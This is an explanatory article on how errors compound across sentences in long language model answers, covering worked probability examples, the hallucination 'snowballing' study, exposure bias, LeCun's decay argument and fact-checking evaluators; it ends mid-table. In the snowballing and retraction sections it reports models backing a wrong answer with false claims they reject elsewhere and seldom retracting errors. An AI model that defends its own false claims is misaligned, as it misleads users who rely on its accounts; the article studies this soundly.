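# Error compounding across sentences in long-form language model generation and how it is measured

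## What does it mean for errors to compound across sentences?

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to estimate which word is likely to come next. It writes by choosing a word, adding it to the text so far and estimating again. Researchers use the term long-form generation when the model writes an answer of several sentences or more, such as a biography or an account of a disease. Long answers tend to mix true statements with false ones. Because the model generates each sentence based on the earlier ones, a false statement near the beginning can influence what comes after it.

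Error compounding, also called error propagation, occurs when an earlier error makes a later error more likely than it would have been after a correct beginning. Compounding is difficult to measure mostly because this requires a comparison with an answer that the model did not write. A long answer can contain many errors, and they can be close together or more frequent towards the end, without any of them having caused another.

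### How a model writes a long answer

Let an answer consist of the sentences s₁, s₂, …, sₙ. The probability that a model writes exactly this answer is a product with one factor per sentence:

P(s₁, …, sₙ | prompt) = P(s₁ | prompt) × P(s₂ | prompt, s₁) × … × P(sₙ | prompt, s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". The second factor, for example, is the probability of the second sentence given the user's request and the first sentence. Models work in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, so Arora, El Asri and colleagues write the product token by token in *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022). Multiplying the factors for the tokens in each sentence gives the version above. A sentence's prefix is the part of the answer that comes before it.

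The product of conditional probabilities is an identity of probability theory. It holds for any text generated in order, whether or not the errors affect one another, so it does not imply that errors compound. It does show where an earlier error could have an effect, because every later factor is conditioned on s₁. In ordinary generation, the model does not go back and delete s₁. If s₁ is wrong and the model corrects it later, the prefix then contains both the wrong sentence and the correction.

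### A biography with three errors

Suppose that a user asks for the life of Agnes Torvald, an invented Norwegian architect, and that the model answers:

1. Agnes Torvald was a Norwegian novelist.
2. She grew up in Bergen, where her father built boats.
3. She won a national prize for fiction.
4. She moved to Oslo in 1971.
5. She died there at the age of 80.

Torvald designed buildings, her only prize was for architecture, and she moved to Oslo in 1974. The rest is true.

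Sentence 1 has her nationality right and her profession wrong, so marking the whole sentence right or wrong would be crude. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found such a mixture in 40% of the sentences in biographies written by ChatGPT. The study therefore split each answer into atomic facts, or claims, which are short statements that carry one piece of information each. A claim is supported if the chosen evidence (Wikipedia, in this study) backs it, and unsupported otherwise. An unsupported claim is not necessarily false, since the evidence may not cover it.

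The Torvald biography makes nine claims, one in sentence 3 and two in each of the others, and six of them are supported. Factual precision is the share of supported claims:

factual precision = supported claims / all claims = 6/9 ≈ 67%

To score a model, Min and colleagues average this figure over many answers, leaving out the prompts that the model declined to answer.

The 67% precision would be the same if the nine claims were in a different order. It also does not show that the three errors probably have different causes. Sentence 3 names a prize for fiction, which would be plausible for a novelist but hardly for an architect, so this error may well result partly from the one in sentence 1. The wrong year in sentence 4 has no such connection. If the model had begun with "architect", it might have named the right prize, but it would most likely still have got the year wrong.

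The finished text doesn't prove this, though. The model may have associated Torvald's name with a literary prize all along, in which case sentence 3 would have been wrong however the text began. Testing this requires an intervention, which means changing sentence 1 and having the model write the rest again. *From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) does this by replacing the first wrong fact in an answer and counting the errors that follow. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) found models supporting an early wrong answer with claims that the same models rejected when asked about them separately, which gives some reason to suspect that early errors lead to later ones.

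### Accumulation and compounding in twenty sentences

Error accumulation is growth in the number of errors as an answer gets longer. It doesn't require one error to influence another. Suppose each sentence in a 20-sentence answer is either right or wrong, with a 5% chance of being wrong regardless of what came before it. The answer will contain 20 × 0.05 = 1.0 errors on average. The probability that all 20 sentences are right is 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, so about 64% of such answers will contain at least one error, even without compounding.

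Now let an error raise the risk, but only for the sentence directly after it: 15% after a wrong sentence, 5% otherwise. Write pₜ for the overall probability that sentence t is wrong. Then

pₜ₊₁ = 0.15 × pₜ + 0.05 × (1 − pₜ) = 0.05 + 0.10 × pₜ

Starting from p₁ = 5%, this gives 5.5% for the second sentence and 5.55% for the third, and the rate hardly changes after that. The 20 probabilities add up to about 1.1 expected errors per answer, compared with 1 if every sentence had a 5% risk. Tripling the risk after an error adds so little because few sentences directly follow an error, and 85% of those that do are correct, which returns the risk for the next sentence to 5%.

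Suppose instead that the raised rate never goes away. Once any sentence has gone wrong, every later one is wrong with probability 15%. The chance that sentences 1 to t − 1 are all correct is 0.95ᵗ⁻¹, so

pₜ = 0.05 × 0.95ᵗ⁻¹ + 0.15 × (1 − 0.95ᵗ⁻¹) = 0.15 − 0.10 × 0.95ᵗ⁻¹

Adding this up over 20 sentences gives 3.00 − 0.10 × (1 − 0.95²⁰)/0.05 = 3.00 − 1.28, or about 1.7 errors.

| Error rate per sentence | Rate at sentence 20 | Answers with at least one error | Average number of errors |
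|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5% | 5.0% | 64% | 1.00 |
| 15% directly after an error, otherwise 5% | 5.6% | 64% | 1.10 |
| 15% after any earlier error, otherwise 5% | 11.2% | 64% | 1.72 |

How long the effect lasts matters as much as how strong it is. The last two rows have the same strength and differ only in duration. An effect that ends after one correct sentence would have to raise the error rate to about 49%, nearly ten times the base rate, to do as much damage as the permanent one.

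A study that looks only at neighbouring sentences can make the short-lived effect look worse than the permanent one, although the permanent effect is more harmful. The usual statistic is the relative risk, the probability of an error after an error divided by its probability after a correct claim. Calculated over sentences instead of claims, it is 3 for the short-lived effect but about 1.8 for the permanent one, because many of the correct sentences used for comparison come after some earlier error, so the sentences that follow them also have a raised risk of error.

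The share of answers with at least one error is 64% in every row, because compounding begins only after a first error and so cannot change how many answers contain one.

### The argument from exponential decay

The computer scientist Yann LeCun popularized a related objection to language models. If every token has probability e of being wrong, an answer of n tokens is entirely correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. With e at 1%, the chance of a flawless answer halves about every 70 tokens. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and identifies three assumptions behind it: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error is recoverable.

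By the definition above, this is accumulation, because the formula assumes that errors don't affect each other. People still call it compounding, presumably by analogy with compound interest. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula to show that a small gain in accuracy can let a model complete much longer tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of finishing about 69 steps without a mistake, and at 99.9% the figure is about 693. They offer this only as an illustration and go on to test whether the error rate stays constant.

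The assumption that every token has the same error rate is the easiest to doubt. In the Torvald biography, much of the later text depends on the word "novelist" and almost none on "was a". *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) builds on this difference. It argues that perhaps 5% to 10% of tokens involve decisions that depend on distant context, while the rest become easier to predict as text accumulates, so reliability falls much more slowly than (1 − e)ⁿ. The paper synthesizes other people's results and does not measure error rates itself, so this slower decline is a conjecture, though the objection to using a single rate for all tokens does not depend on it.

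Miranda proposes a model of recovery with two states, on track and off track, and some chance of getting back on track at each step. The two 15% cases in the table are extremes of this kind of model, in which the raised risk ends either at the first correct sentence or never. If each correct sentence has a one-in-five chance of ending the raised risk, the average is about 1.35 errors. Miranda mainly considers systems in which a separate program, such as a proof checker, rejects invalid steps. A model writing a biography usually has no such help, and how readily it recovers has to be measured by experiment.

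Two older studies reached different answers to that question. Arora and colleagues borrowed a result from imitation learning, the training of a program to copy an expert's decisions. If the average error per step is ε when the text so far comes from the expert, the total error over T steps of the program's own writing lies between Tε and T²ε. Errors don't compound at the lower limit, while near the upper limit the error per step grows with length. (They call this growth "accumulation of errors", so "accumulation" has a different meaning in their paper.) Their measure of excess errors is the percentage by which the total exceeds the lower limit. In the table, this is 10% for the short-lived effect and 72% for the permanent one. In texts of up to 512 tokens from GPT-2, a small early model, they found that the total error grew close to quadratically with length.

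He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, found the opposite tendency. When they gave models prefixes of shuffled words, the models soon returned to passable prose. Replacing a model's own prefix with human text improved its output only slightly, and the improvement did not grow with the length of the prefix. Arora and colleagues compared the model's word probabilities with those of a reference model, and He and colleagues scored the general quality and variety of the text. Neither study checked facts, and a model can recover its grammar after a garbled prefix but still make false statements.

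### Other reasons why errors cluster or come late

Min and colleagues observed that, for every model they tested, the later part of a biography contains more unsupported claims than the earlier part. They suggested two causes. Early sentences cover facts such as nationality and profession, which the training text mentions often, and errors may also propagate from earlier sentences to later ones. Either cause would produce this pattern, so the pattern alone can't show which is responsible. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested rival explanations in separate experiments in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*.

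A rival explanation for errors late in an answer is that the model runs out of facts it has learned well. On this account, it starts with the safest material and must turn to obscure details to fill, say, 500 words, so the claims it is most likely to get wrong come late. Zhao and colleagues tested this by holding the length of the answer fixed while varying how much the model had to say about each topic.

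Later sentences may also be worse because the context is longer. A long prefix may be harder to use than a short one even if every word of it is true. The right way to measure this effect is to compare early and late performance after a prefix with no errors in it. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) point out in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* that in real answers, a longer prefix has also had more opportunities for error. They edit the prefix to separate the effect of length from the effect of errors.

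Errors can also cluster because some subjects are hard from beginning to end. In the tests by Min and colleagues, ChatGPT's factual precision fell from 80% to 16% as the people it wrote about became rarer in the training text. Such differences in difficulty can look almost exactly like compounding. Suppose three quarters of subjects are easy, with 1% of sentences wrong, and one quarter are hard, with 17% wrong, and errors are independent within every answer. The overall error rate is again 5%. But 85% of all errors occur in answers about hard subjects, so the sentence after an error is wrong with probability 0.85 × 17% + 0.15 × 1% ≈ 14.6%, compared with 4.5% after a correct sentence. Pooling these answers would give nearly the same 15% and 5% as in the compounding example, although no error had influenced any other.

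Economists faced this problem when they asked whether unemployment makes a person more likely to be unemployed again. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, calls a real effect of past events true state dependence, and an apparent effect caused by lasting differences between people spurious state dependence. He explains the difference with urns from which people draw red and black balls, where red represents the event. If everyone has an identical urn and puts each ball back, past draws don't help predict later ones, as with independent errors. If the urns differ in their mix of colours, drawing a red ball is evidence about the urn's mix but doesn't change it, just as an error may be a sign of a hard subject without causing later errors. In true state dependence, drawing a red ball adds more red balls to the urn. These may stay permanently or be removed at the next black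 draw, much like the permanent and short-lived effects in the table.

Comparing claims within the same answer controls for differences in difficulty between subjects. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) does this partially by counting only answers that contain both supported and unsupported claims. This removes the subjects on which a model gets everything right or everything wrong, but the remaining ones can still differ in difficulty.

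Even a perfect comparison within answers would not be enough to show compounding, because the chance of an error can change over the course of an answer for other reasons. Heckman's scheme represents this with another urn, whose contents change gradually and at random, whatever colour is drawn. For example, a biography may cover a poorly documented childhood and then a famous career. Errors will then cluster in the childhood passage even without compounding. An intervention at a fixed point in the text also rules out this explanation, because it changes only the truth of the earlier sentence and keeps the subject, the passage and the length of the prefix the same.

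## Why might one false sentence lead to another?

An early false sentence could make later ones less accurate in at least three ways, each of which puts different later sentences at risk.

### Three routes from one error to the next

A model may make new claims to support an answer it has already given. Suppose a user asks whether Agnes Torvald ever published a novel, and the model begins with "Yes". In most human writing, a title and perhaps a date would follow. If she never published a novel, any title the model gives will be false. This "commitment" can occur because the first word stays in the prefix, and explanations in the model's training texts nearly always agree with the answers they explain.

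A later sentence can also presuppose the error. "Her novels appeared in twelve languages" would be false whatever the number, because there were no novels. Words such as "there" can have the same effect. If sentence 4 of the biography wrongly said that Torvald moved to Stockholm, "She died there at the age of 80" would become false, although its wording is unchanged and the age is right. The text would then contain one more false claim, even though the model made no second mistake.

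The third route needs no logical connection between the false sentences. Errors are concentrated in some documents, so a prefix with many errors resembles text in which more errors follow. Suppose that three quarters of the biographies in the training text come from careful authors, who get 1% of sentences wrong, and the rest from careless ones, who get 17% wrong. These are the same figures as in the earlier example of easy and hard subjects, so a sentence is again wrong with probability 14.6% after an error and 4.5% after a correct sentence. No error in these human biographies caused another. But a model that has learned their statistics perfectly will reproduce both probabilities, and in its writing, replacing a correct sentence with a false one does raise the risk of error in the next sentence from 4.5% to 14.6%. In Heckman's terms, spurious state dependence in the training text has become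 true state dependence in the model. This can only happen if the model detects some sign that the earlier sentence is false, or at least typical of careless writing.

Sinha and colleagues call a similar effect in long tasks "self-conditioning." Chakrabarti attributes the errors in long answers to self-conditioning during generation rather than to training.

If commitment is responsible, the extra errors should be claims that support the first false one. Presupposition affects only sentences that can't be true unless the false one is. A bad prefix makes errors more likely in everything after it, including unrelated facts such as the year Torvald moved to Oslo.

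### The snowballing study

Zhang and colleagues designed their study of snowballing around a model's commitment to an answer it has already given. They wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions for which justifying a wrong answer requires a false claim that is easy to check.

In one set, each question is whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime. All 500 numbers are prime, so a model that answers "No" can justify this only with a false factorization. In another, each question is whether any US senator has represented a certain state and attended a certain college. The researchers removed every combination for which such a senator exists, so a model that answers "Yes" can justify this only by naming someone who doesn't fit. In the remaining set, each question lists twelve one-way flights among 14 cities, and the model has to say whether a series of these flights leads from one city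 to another. No such series exists, so a model that answers "Yes" can justify this only by making up a flight.

"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions in the spring of 2023. The 2024 conference version added Meta's open model LLaMA-2-70B-chat. GPT-4 began its reply with "Yes" or "No" 95.67% of the time, and GPT-3.5 98.40% of the time. Many of these answers were wrong, and the models always went on to justify them.

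In one example, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether 9677 is prime. It answered no and gave the factorization 13 × 745, which actually equals 9685. They then asked in a new session, without the earlier answer in the prefix, whether 9677 is divisible by 13, and GPT-4 answered that it is not.

For every wrong answer, Zhang and colleagues tested the model's claim in a new session and counted it as a snowballed hallucination if the model rejected it. On their conference poster, they call the share of false claims that a model rejects the "snowball rate", though "recognition rate" is a more neutral name. The rate averaged 67% for GPT-3.5, 87% for GPT-4 and 94% for LLaMA-2-70B-chat across the three sets.

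| Model | Primes: wrong answers | Primes: recognized | Senators: wrong answers | Senators: recognized | Flights: wrong answers | Flights: recognized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 67.8% | 36.9% | 30.6% | 64.1% | 82.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4 | 74.8% | 92.5% | 87.0% | 74.3% | 88.4% | 94.3% |
| LLaMA-2-70B-chat | 49.6% | 86.7% | 53.0% | 97.0% | 97.4% | 97.3% |

Despite its average, GPT-3.5 had a very low rate on primes, where it accepted most of its own false factorizations. The average is also slightly too high because the study reports 68.6% for the senators, but 98 out of 153 is 64.1%. Correcting this lowers the average to 66%.

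### What a model can work out before its first word

Almost all current language models are transformers, which perform a fixed amount of computation for each token. If a model is asked whether 9677 is prime and its first token is "Yes" or "No", it has to determine the answer within the computation for that one token. A person would try dividing by 2, 3, 5 and so on up to 97. A model can spread this kind of work over many tokens by writing down intermediate results, but only if it does so before answering.

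Zhang and colleagues support this with a theorem by Merrill and Sabharwal. In a single step, a transformer of limited numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that split into parts a computer can work on all at once. Zhang and colleagues argue that testing for primes and finding routes are outside this class if some widely held conjectures are true.

The theorem is about inputs that can grow without limit, and according to a footnote in the paper, it applies only above a certain size. It is unclear whether numbers below 20,000 are large enough, since a stored table of primes would answer each of the 500 questions in one step. The theorem also doesn't cover the questions about senators. It gives good reason to expect guessing, but it doesn't prove that these models had to guess.

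If answering too early causes the errors, reasoning before answering should help. Zhang and colleagues tried this by adding "Let's think step by step" to each question. They also made harder versions that combined three problems in one question, such as whether any of three numbers is not prime.

| Model | Prompt | Primes: wrong | Senators: wrong | Flights: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Direct | 67.8% | 30.6% | 82.0% |
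| GPT-3.5 | Step by step | 0.4% | 0% | 27.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | Step by step, three problems | 42.8% | 39.6% | 98.2% |
| GPT-4 | Direct | 74.8% | 87.0% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4 | Step by step | 7.4% | 0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4 | Step by step, three problems | 70.4% | 60.2% | 40.0% |
| LLaMA-2-70B-chat | Direct | 49.6% | 53.0% | 97.4% |
| LLaMA-2-70B-chat | Step by step | 73.4% | 40.0% | 87.2% |

The prompt removed most of the two OpenAI models' errors on single problems. LLaMA-2-70B-chat's average barely changed, and it did much worse on primes. Many errors returned on the threefold questions. Some increase is inevitable with three chances to go wrong, but GPT-4's increase was larger than that would explain. It got 7.4% of single prime problems wrong, so if its errors were independent, it would get about 21% of the threefold questions wrong. It got 70% wrong. Zhang and colleagues looked through the replies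 and found that the models were again committing to answers too early.

Working step by step also creates new places for an error to spread. In one reply, GPT-3.5 wrote that three flights left city E, when there were only two, and in the next step it chose the nonexistent third flight, to city C. When asked about that flight separately, the model rejected it. The second error is closer to presupposition than to defending a verdict, because the model had not yet given an answer.

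Other ways of choosing words did not consistently reduce errors. More random sampling barely changed the error rates. Beam search keeps several candidate texts (ten in this test), so it might drop one that begins badly. It lowered LLaMA-2-70B-chat's error rate on primes from 49.6% to 35.2% but raised it on senators from 53% to 73%.

The gains from step-by-step prompting are only weak evidence for the commitment account. The prompt postpones the answer but also gives the model more computation, and the extra computation could improve accuracy even if a premature "No" did not influence the sentences after it.

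### Does recognizing a false claim show what caused it?

When GPT-4 rejects 13 as a factor of 9677, missing knowledge no longer fully explains its earlier claim that 13 is a factor. But the initial "No" may not have caused that claim. Checking a given factor is easier than finding one, which writing a factorization requires, so a model might produce false factorizations of 9677 even with no earlier answer to justify.

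The missing experiment is to make the model begin with "Yes" and see what it writes. It would presumably not then factorize the number, so it remains quite plausible that commitment to the "No" leads to the factorization. But the two could also have a common cause. For instance, something about the digits might make the model likely to treat the number as composite both times.

A second difficulty is that the prime-number checks concern only false factors, so the right reply is always "No". A model that answered "No" to everything would get all 500 original questions wrong and then "recognize" all 500 errors without doing any arithmetic. The results of a March 2024 rerun, which Zhang and colleagues report in the appendix, look similar. GPT-3.5 got 94.6% of the prime questions wrong and rejected 99.4% of its own factorizations, up from 36.9% a year earlier. Its arithmetic may have improved,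 but a drift towards "No" would have raised both figures.

A constant preference for "No" can't explain the other two sets, where the model first has to wrongly say "Yes" and then correctly say "No". A preference that depends on wording could still explain them. For example, a model might tend to agree that some senator exists but doubt claims about a named one.

The appendix has no control test that mixes in true claims, such as real factors and real flights, to see whether the model accepts them. The checks on senators do include some true claims by accident, because the state and the college are separate questions. In a printed example, GPT-4 correctly confirms that John P. Hale represented New Hampshire and then denies that he attended the University of Pennsylvania. The study gives no figure for how often the models confirmed the true claims.

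A later experiment avoids the problem by asking open questions, which a model can't answer with a habitual "No". Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, asked three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to name, for example, a politician born in New York City. If a model named Hillary Clinton, they asked it in a separate session where she was born, and kept the example only if its reply contradicted the first answer. They then let the model continue from its wrong answer. The models took the answer back in only 1.5% to 26% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions.

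So a model can have the right information and still leave its error uncorrected. Yang and Jia's measurements of the models' internal activity suggest that it isn't defending something it "knows" to be false. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads this activity, to separate right from wrong answers on unrelated questions. When they applied the probe to the models' own wrong answers, its output was often typical of a right answer. The probe predicted correctness poorly, but it was much better at predicting whether the model would retract an answer.

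When Yang and Jia shifted the models' internal activity towards the "wrong answer" reading, the models withdrew more than 70% of all their answers. Shifting it the other way led them to withdraw almost none. While writing, a model seems not to use the information that the separate question brings up. The recognition rate is therefore a doubtful measure of what a model "knew" when it wrote a false claim.

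An error can also affect later sentences when the model has not stored the right answer. In the experiment where Sadi and colleagues edited the first error in each answer, the models had stored the right answer to only 2 of the 111 questions.

The snowballing study also didn't test long-form answers. A biography, for example, doesn't open with a verdict that the rest must justify. In the first version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues only hypothesized that snowballing occurs in open-ended text.

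### Exposure bias

During training, a model learns to predict each word of a human text from the human words before it, a method called teacher forcing. When it generates an answer, it instead predicts from its own earlier words, which may be wrong in ways the human texts were not. This difference is called exposure bias, and Zhang and colleagues consider it the likely cause of snowballing. They add that writers usually correct their mistakes before publication, so the text a model learns from contains few examples of a mistake followed by its correction.

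In both exposure bias and the third route above, the prefix leads to later errors, but for nearly opposite reasons. In the example of careful and careless authors, the model has learned human text so well that it continues a careless document carelessly. With exposure bias, the prefix is unlike anything in the training text, so the model has learned little about how to continue it. But an unfamiliar prefix need not make the continuation false. A commenter on the forum post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* objects to the inference from unfamiliar text to incoherent or untrue text.

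Teacher forcing can also cause errors earlier, by failing to teach the model how to make the first decision. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) demonstrates this with a small puzzle. Several paths lead from a central point, and the model must write down the one that ends at a given goal. In training it always sees the correct path so far, so after the first step it only has to look up which point comes next. The first step is the only hard one, and the model learns almost nothing about how to choose it.

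When the model has to write the whole path itself, it can only guess where to start, and it may then follow the wrong path without making another mistake. Both types of model that Bachmann and Nagarajan trained failed on new puzzles of the same kind. Training the model to predict several steps at once, with the correct path hidden, solved the problem in some settings. The puzzle is artificial, but it is a clear case of every later step being wrong even though each follows correctly from the one before.

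### How much could a single error cost?

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the upper limit of T²ε that Arora and colleagues borrowed from imitation learning. It limits how many more mistakes a program makes than the expert it imitates, where ε is the program's error rate in situations the expert encounters.

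The reasoning is short. Until its first mistake, the program is in situations that the expert could have reached, so the chance that the first mistake comes at any particular step is at most ε (assuming the same rate at every step). After that it may be somewhere the expert never went, and nothing is known about how it will behave. In the worst case, every remaining step is wrong. A first mistake at step 1 then costs T mistakes, one at step 2 costs T − 1, and so on:

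expected mistakes ≤ ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε × T(T + 1)/2 ≤ εT²

For a 20-sentence answer with ε = 5%, the upper bound εT² is 20, which is already the most false sentences the answer could contain. The middle expression gives 10.5. A model that writes only false sentences after its first error would average about 7.8 errors, compared with 1 if errors were independent. The quadratic growth is easier to see when errors are rare. At ε = 0.1%, going from 20 to 40 sentences doubles the expected number of errors if they are independent, from 0.02 to 0.04, but nearly quadruples it in the worst case, from 0.21 to 0.81.

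In some tasks, one error really can make many later outputs wrong. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen whose formula fits a chain in which each output should repeat the one before. An error makes every later output wrong until a second error happens to cancel the first. With 20 steps and a 5% error rate per step, this gives about 6 wrong outputs on average.

Errors compound much less in some other tasks, which a second theorem in the same paper covers. Let u be the largest extra cost that one wrong move can cause if the expert takes over right after it. The total extra cost is then at most uTε, where ε must be the error rate in the situations the program itself gets into. This bound grows only in proportion to length as long as u doesn't grow with T. In a biography, u is roughly the largest number of false claims that one false sentence could lead to if a perfectly informed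 writer continued from there. A wrong birth year might make every later mention of the subject's age wrong, but a wrong school name would probably not lead to other errors.

Ross and colleagues also proposed a training method, DAgger, that lets the program act, records what the expert would have done in the situations it reached, and trains it on those as well. But better training helps only where the task allows the program to recover from mistakes. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the quadratic growth to an inability to "get back on track" and proves that, in the worst case, even being able to consult the expert during training brings no improvement.

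### Self-recovery

Arora and colleagues disagreed with He and colleagues about whether language models recover from their errors. Arora and colleagues measured the near-quadratic growth in a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters, and their reference model was another GPT-2 further trained on Wikipedia articles.

He et al. made a more direct comparison by dividing the score for continuations of human text by the score for continuations of the model's own text. A ratio of 1 means the model's own prefix did no harm. For prefixes of 20 to 60 words, the ratio for their transformer stayed between 0.998 and 1.008 on all five measures of quality and variety. When they shuffled the words of the human prefix, the ratio on one common measure rose from 1.06 at 20 words to 1.10 at 60. Damage to the prefix can therefore carry over into the continuation and grow with length, but the model's ordinary output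 had far too little damage to show this effect.

Self-recovery is their name for a model's return to passable prose after a damaged prefix. In one of their printed samples, a model given a prefix of random words wrote a grammatical sentence about a party official who had died of "mild cancer of the left foot". In a study of fluency, this counts as a partial recovery because the sentence has the structure of English. Grammar depends largely on the last few words, so a model can recover its grammar fairly soon after a garbled passage, but a false profession in the first sentence of a biography stays relevant to the end.

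### LeCun's argument and the replies

LeCun (2024) made the best-known claim that language models cannot recover in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard. He illustrated it with a large tree containing every possible sequence of tokens and a smaller tree inside it containing the correct answers. The e in (1 − e)ⁿ is the probability that a token leaves the smaller tree. LeCun concluded that such models are "doomed" and that this is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

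The drawing shows why LeCun treats errors as permanent. If "correct" means free of any false statement, a text that contains one stays outside the smaller tree of correct texts, whatever the model writes later.

The usual reply is that errors are not independent. LeCun has called independence a strong assumption himself, in an interview that Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, discusses. But the argument doesn't really need it. Let eₜ be the probability that token t leaves the tree when all earlier tokens are still inside. Then

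P(correct) = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − eₙ)

holds exactly, however errors affect one another, because only the first error counts. LeCun's conclusion does require that eₜ not fall too fast. If the risks shrink quickly enough for their sum to stay finite, the product never falls to zero, no matter how long the answer is (as long as no single step is certain to fail). The dispute is therefore about whether correct text makes the next token safer.

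Arbuzov and colleagues argue that it does for most tokens. They use one error rate for the k tokens that carry real decisions and a much lower one for the other n − k:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If k stops growing and e_non approaches zero, extra length adds almost no risk of error. This may fairly describe an argument that develops a few premises. It fits a biography less well, because each new sentence usually adds facts, and Arbuzov and colleagues count factual claims among the key tokens. In a biography, k would grow roughly in proportion to length, and the decline would again be exponential, but slower.

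Another reply is that an answer can contain errors and still be acceptable. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) counts an output as acceptable if it lies within a fixed distance of the right one, for example if a program fails no more than a certain number of tests. This makes a large difference for short answers. If each of 20 sentences has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of a perfect answer is 36%, but the chance of at most one error is 74%. As answers get longer, they still become likely to exceed a fixed limit on errors, but not necessarily one that grows with length. At the same error rate, 92% of 20-sentence answers and 99% of 100-sentence answers would have at most 10% of their sentences wrong. Factual precision is also a proportion, so it can hold steady while flawless answers become rare.

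Errors can also be repaired. Bachmann and Nagarajan note that the formula assumes a model is nearly always right about the next token. A program that checks each step and goes back when it finds a mistake could make such a model reliable. Miranda proposes to test this by fitting both (1 − e)ⁿ and the model with recovery to success rates at different lengths. Without a checker, a model has to detect its own errors, and the low rates that Yang and Jia measured suggest that ordinary models seldom do. They left out reasoning models, which write long preliminary work before answering and often correct it as they go.

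LeCun has not changed his conclusion. He repeated the word "doomed" in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, and Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he still considers large language models a dead end. His reasons have shifted somewhat. In the Harvard lecture, he listed mathematics among the things these models are not good at. By October 2026, he held that predicting the next word works very well for programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, and that the difficulty lies with the physical world. This account comes from 凤凰网's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese report that relays The Korea Herald.

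That concession poses a problem for the formula. Programs and proofs are long, and a single wrong step can ruin them, so the compounding described by (1 − e)ⁿ should affect them more than almost any other text. However, tests and proof checkers can catch wrong steps in them.

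## How is each claim in a long answer labelled as supported or not?

No proof checker exists for a biography, so to find out whether its errors compound, researchers must first list its claims in order and label each one as supported or not. Doing this by hand is slow and cost Min and colleagues about $4 per biography, so language models now do most of the checking. But the checking model also makes mistakes, some of which look just like compounding in the labels.

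### One sentence in five steps

Take the last sentence of the Torvald biography, "She died there at the age of 80."

A language model first splits the sentence "She died there at the age of 80" into two claims, "She died there" and "She died at the age of 80". Nobody could check these claims without knowing who "she" is and where "there" is, so the model then rewrites them as "Agnes Torvald died in Oslo" and "Agnes Torvald died at the age of 80". Researchers call this rewriting decontextualization.

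The third step is to retrieve evidence, usually from Wikipedia or a web search. Suppose this finds an article stating that Torvald was born in March 1931 and died in Oslo in June 2011. In the fourth step, a model acting as judge compares each claim with the evidence. The article gives the place of death directly, and the age at death follows from subtracting the dates, so the judge labels both claims as supported.

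Finally, the labels go back into the order of the text. Zhao and colleagues write 0 for a supported claim and 1 for an unsupported one. With bars between the sentences, the whole biography becomes

0 1 | 0 0 | 1 | 0 1 | 0 0

The ones stand for "novelist", the fiction prize and the year 1971. Unlike factual precision, a measurement of compounding depends on this last step.

### Four evaluators

FActScore, the method of Min and colleagues, looks for evidence only in the subject's own Wikipedia article. It picks five short passages from the article and asks a model whether the claim is true or false. It skips the rewriting step, which matters little when a claim says "she", because the article is about her. But the method has trouble with claims about anything else. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that names Taylor Hackford as the director of *The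 Devil's Advocate*. That is true, but Flaherty's article doesn't mention it, so FActScore marks the claim as unsupported.

SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) checks claims using Google Search. It rewrites each claim, discards those it classifies as irrelevant, and writes and runs five search queries for each remaining claim before labelling it as supported or not. The original version used GPT-3.5 for this, according to *HalluLens* (2025). More searching does not always help. When Zhao and colleagues had SAFE check whether the film *City of God* was nominated for four Academy Awards, several searches returned the same snippet, "75 wins & 50 nominations", and SAFE rejected the true claim.

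Both methods try to check everything, including opinions and advice. VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. The extracting model is given up to three sentences before the current one and one after it, so it can resolve pronouns while extracting claims. Each claim then serves as its own search query. Human raters preferred SAFE's lists of claims to VeriScore's in only 26 of 360 judgements, but they were asked to prefer lists with little unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore is designed to produce.

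BAFE, by Zhao and colleagues, combines the first two approaches. It first checks each claim against Wikipedia, as FActScore does. Only if that check rejects the claim does BAFE rewrite it and run a single Google search. The second stage can therefore correct the first when it rejects a true claim, but not when it accepts a false one.

### How often do the labels agree with people?

To validate BAFE, Zhao and colleagues had three annotators check 786 claims from 18 biographies written by three models. All three annotators agreed on 685 claims. Fleiss' κ, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.77. The researchers treated the majority vote as the truth.

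| Method | Agreement with the majority vote | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
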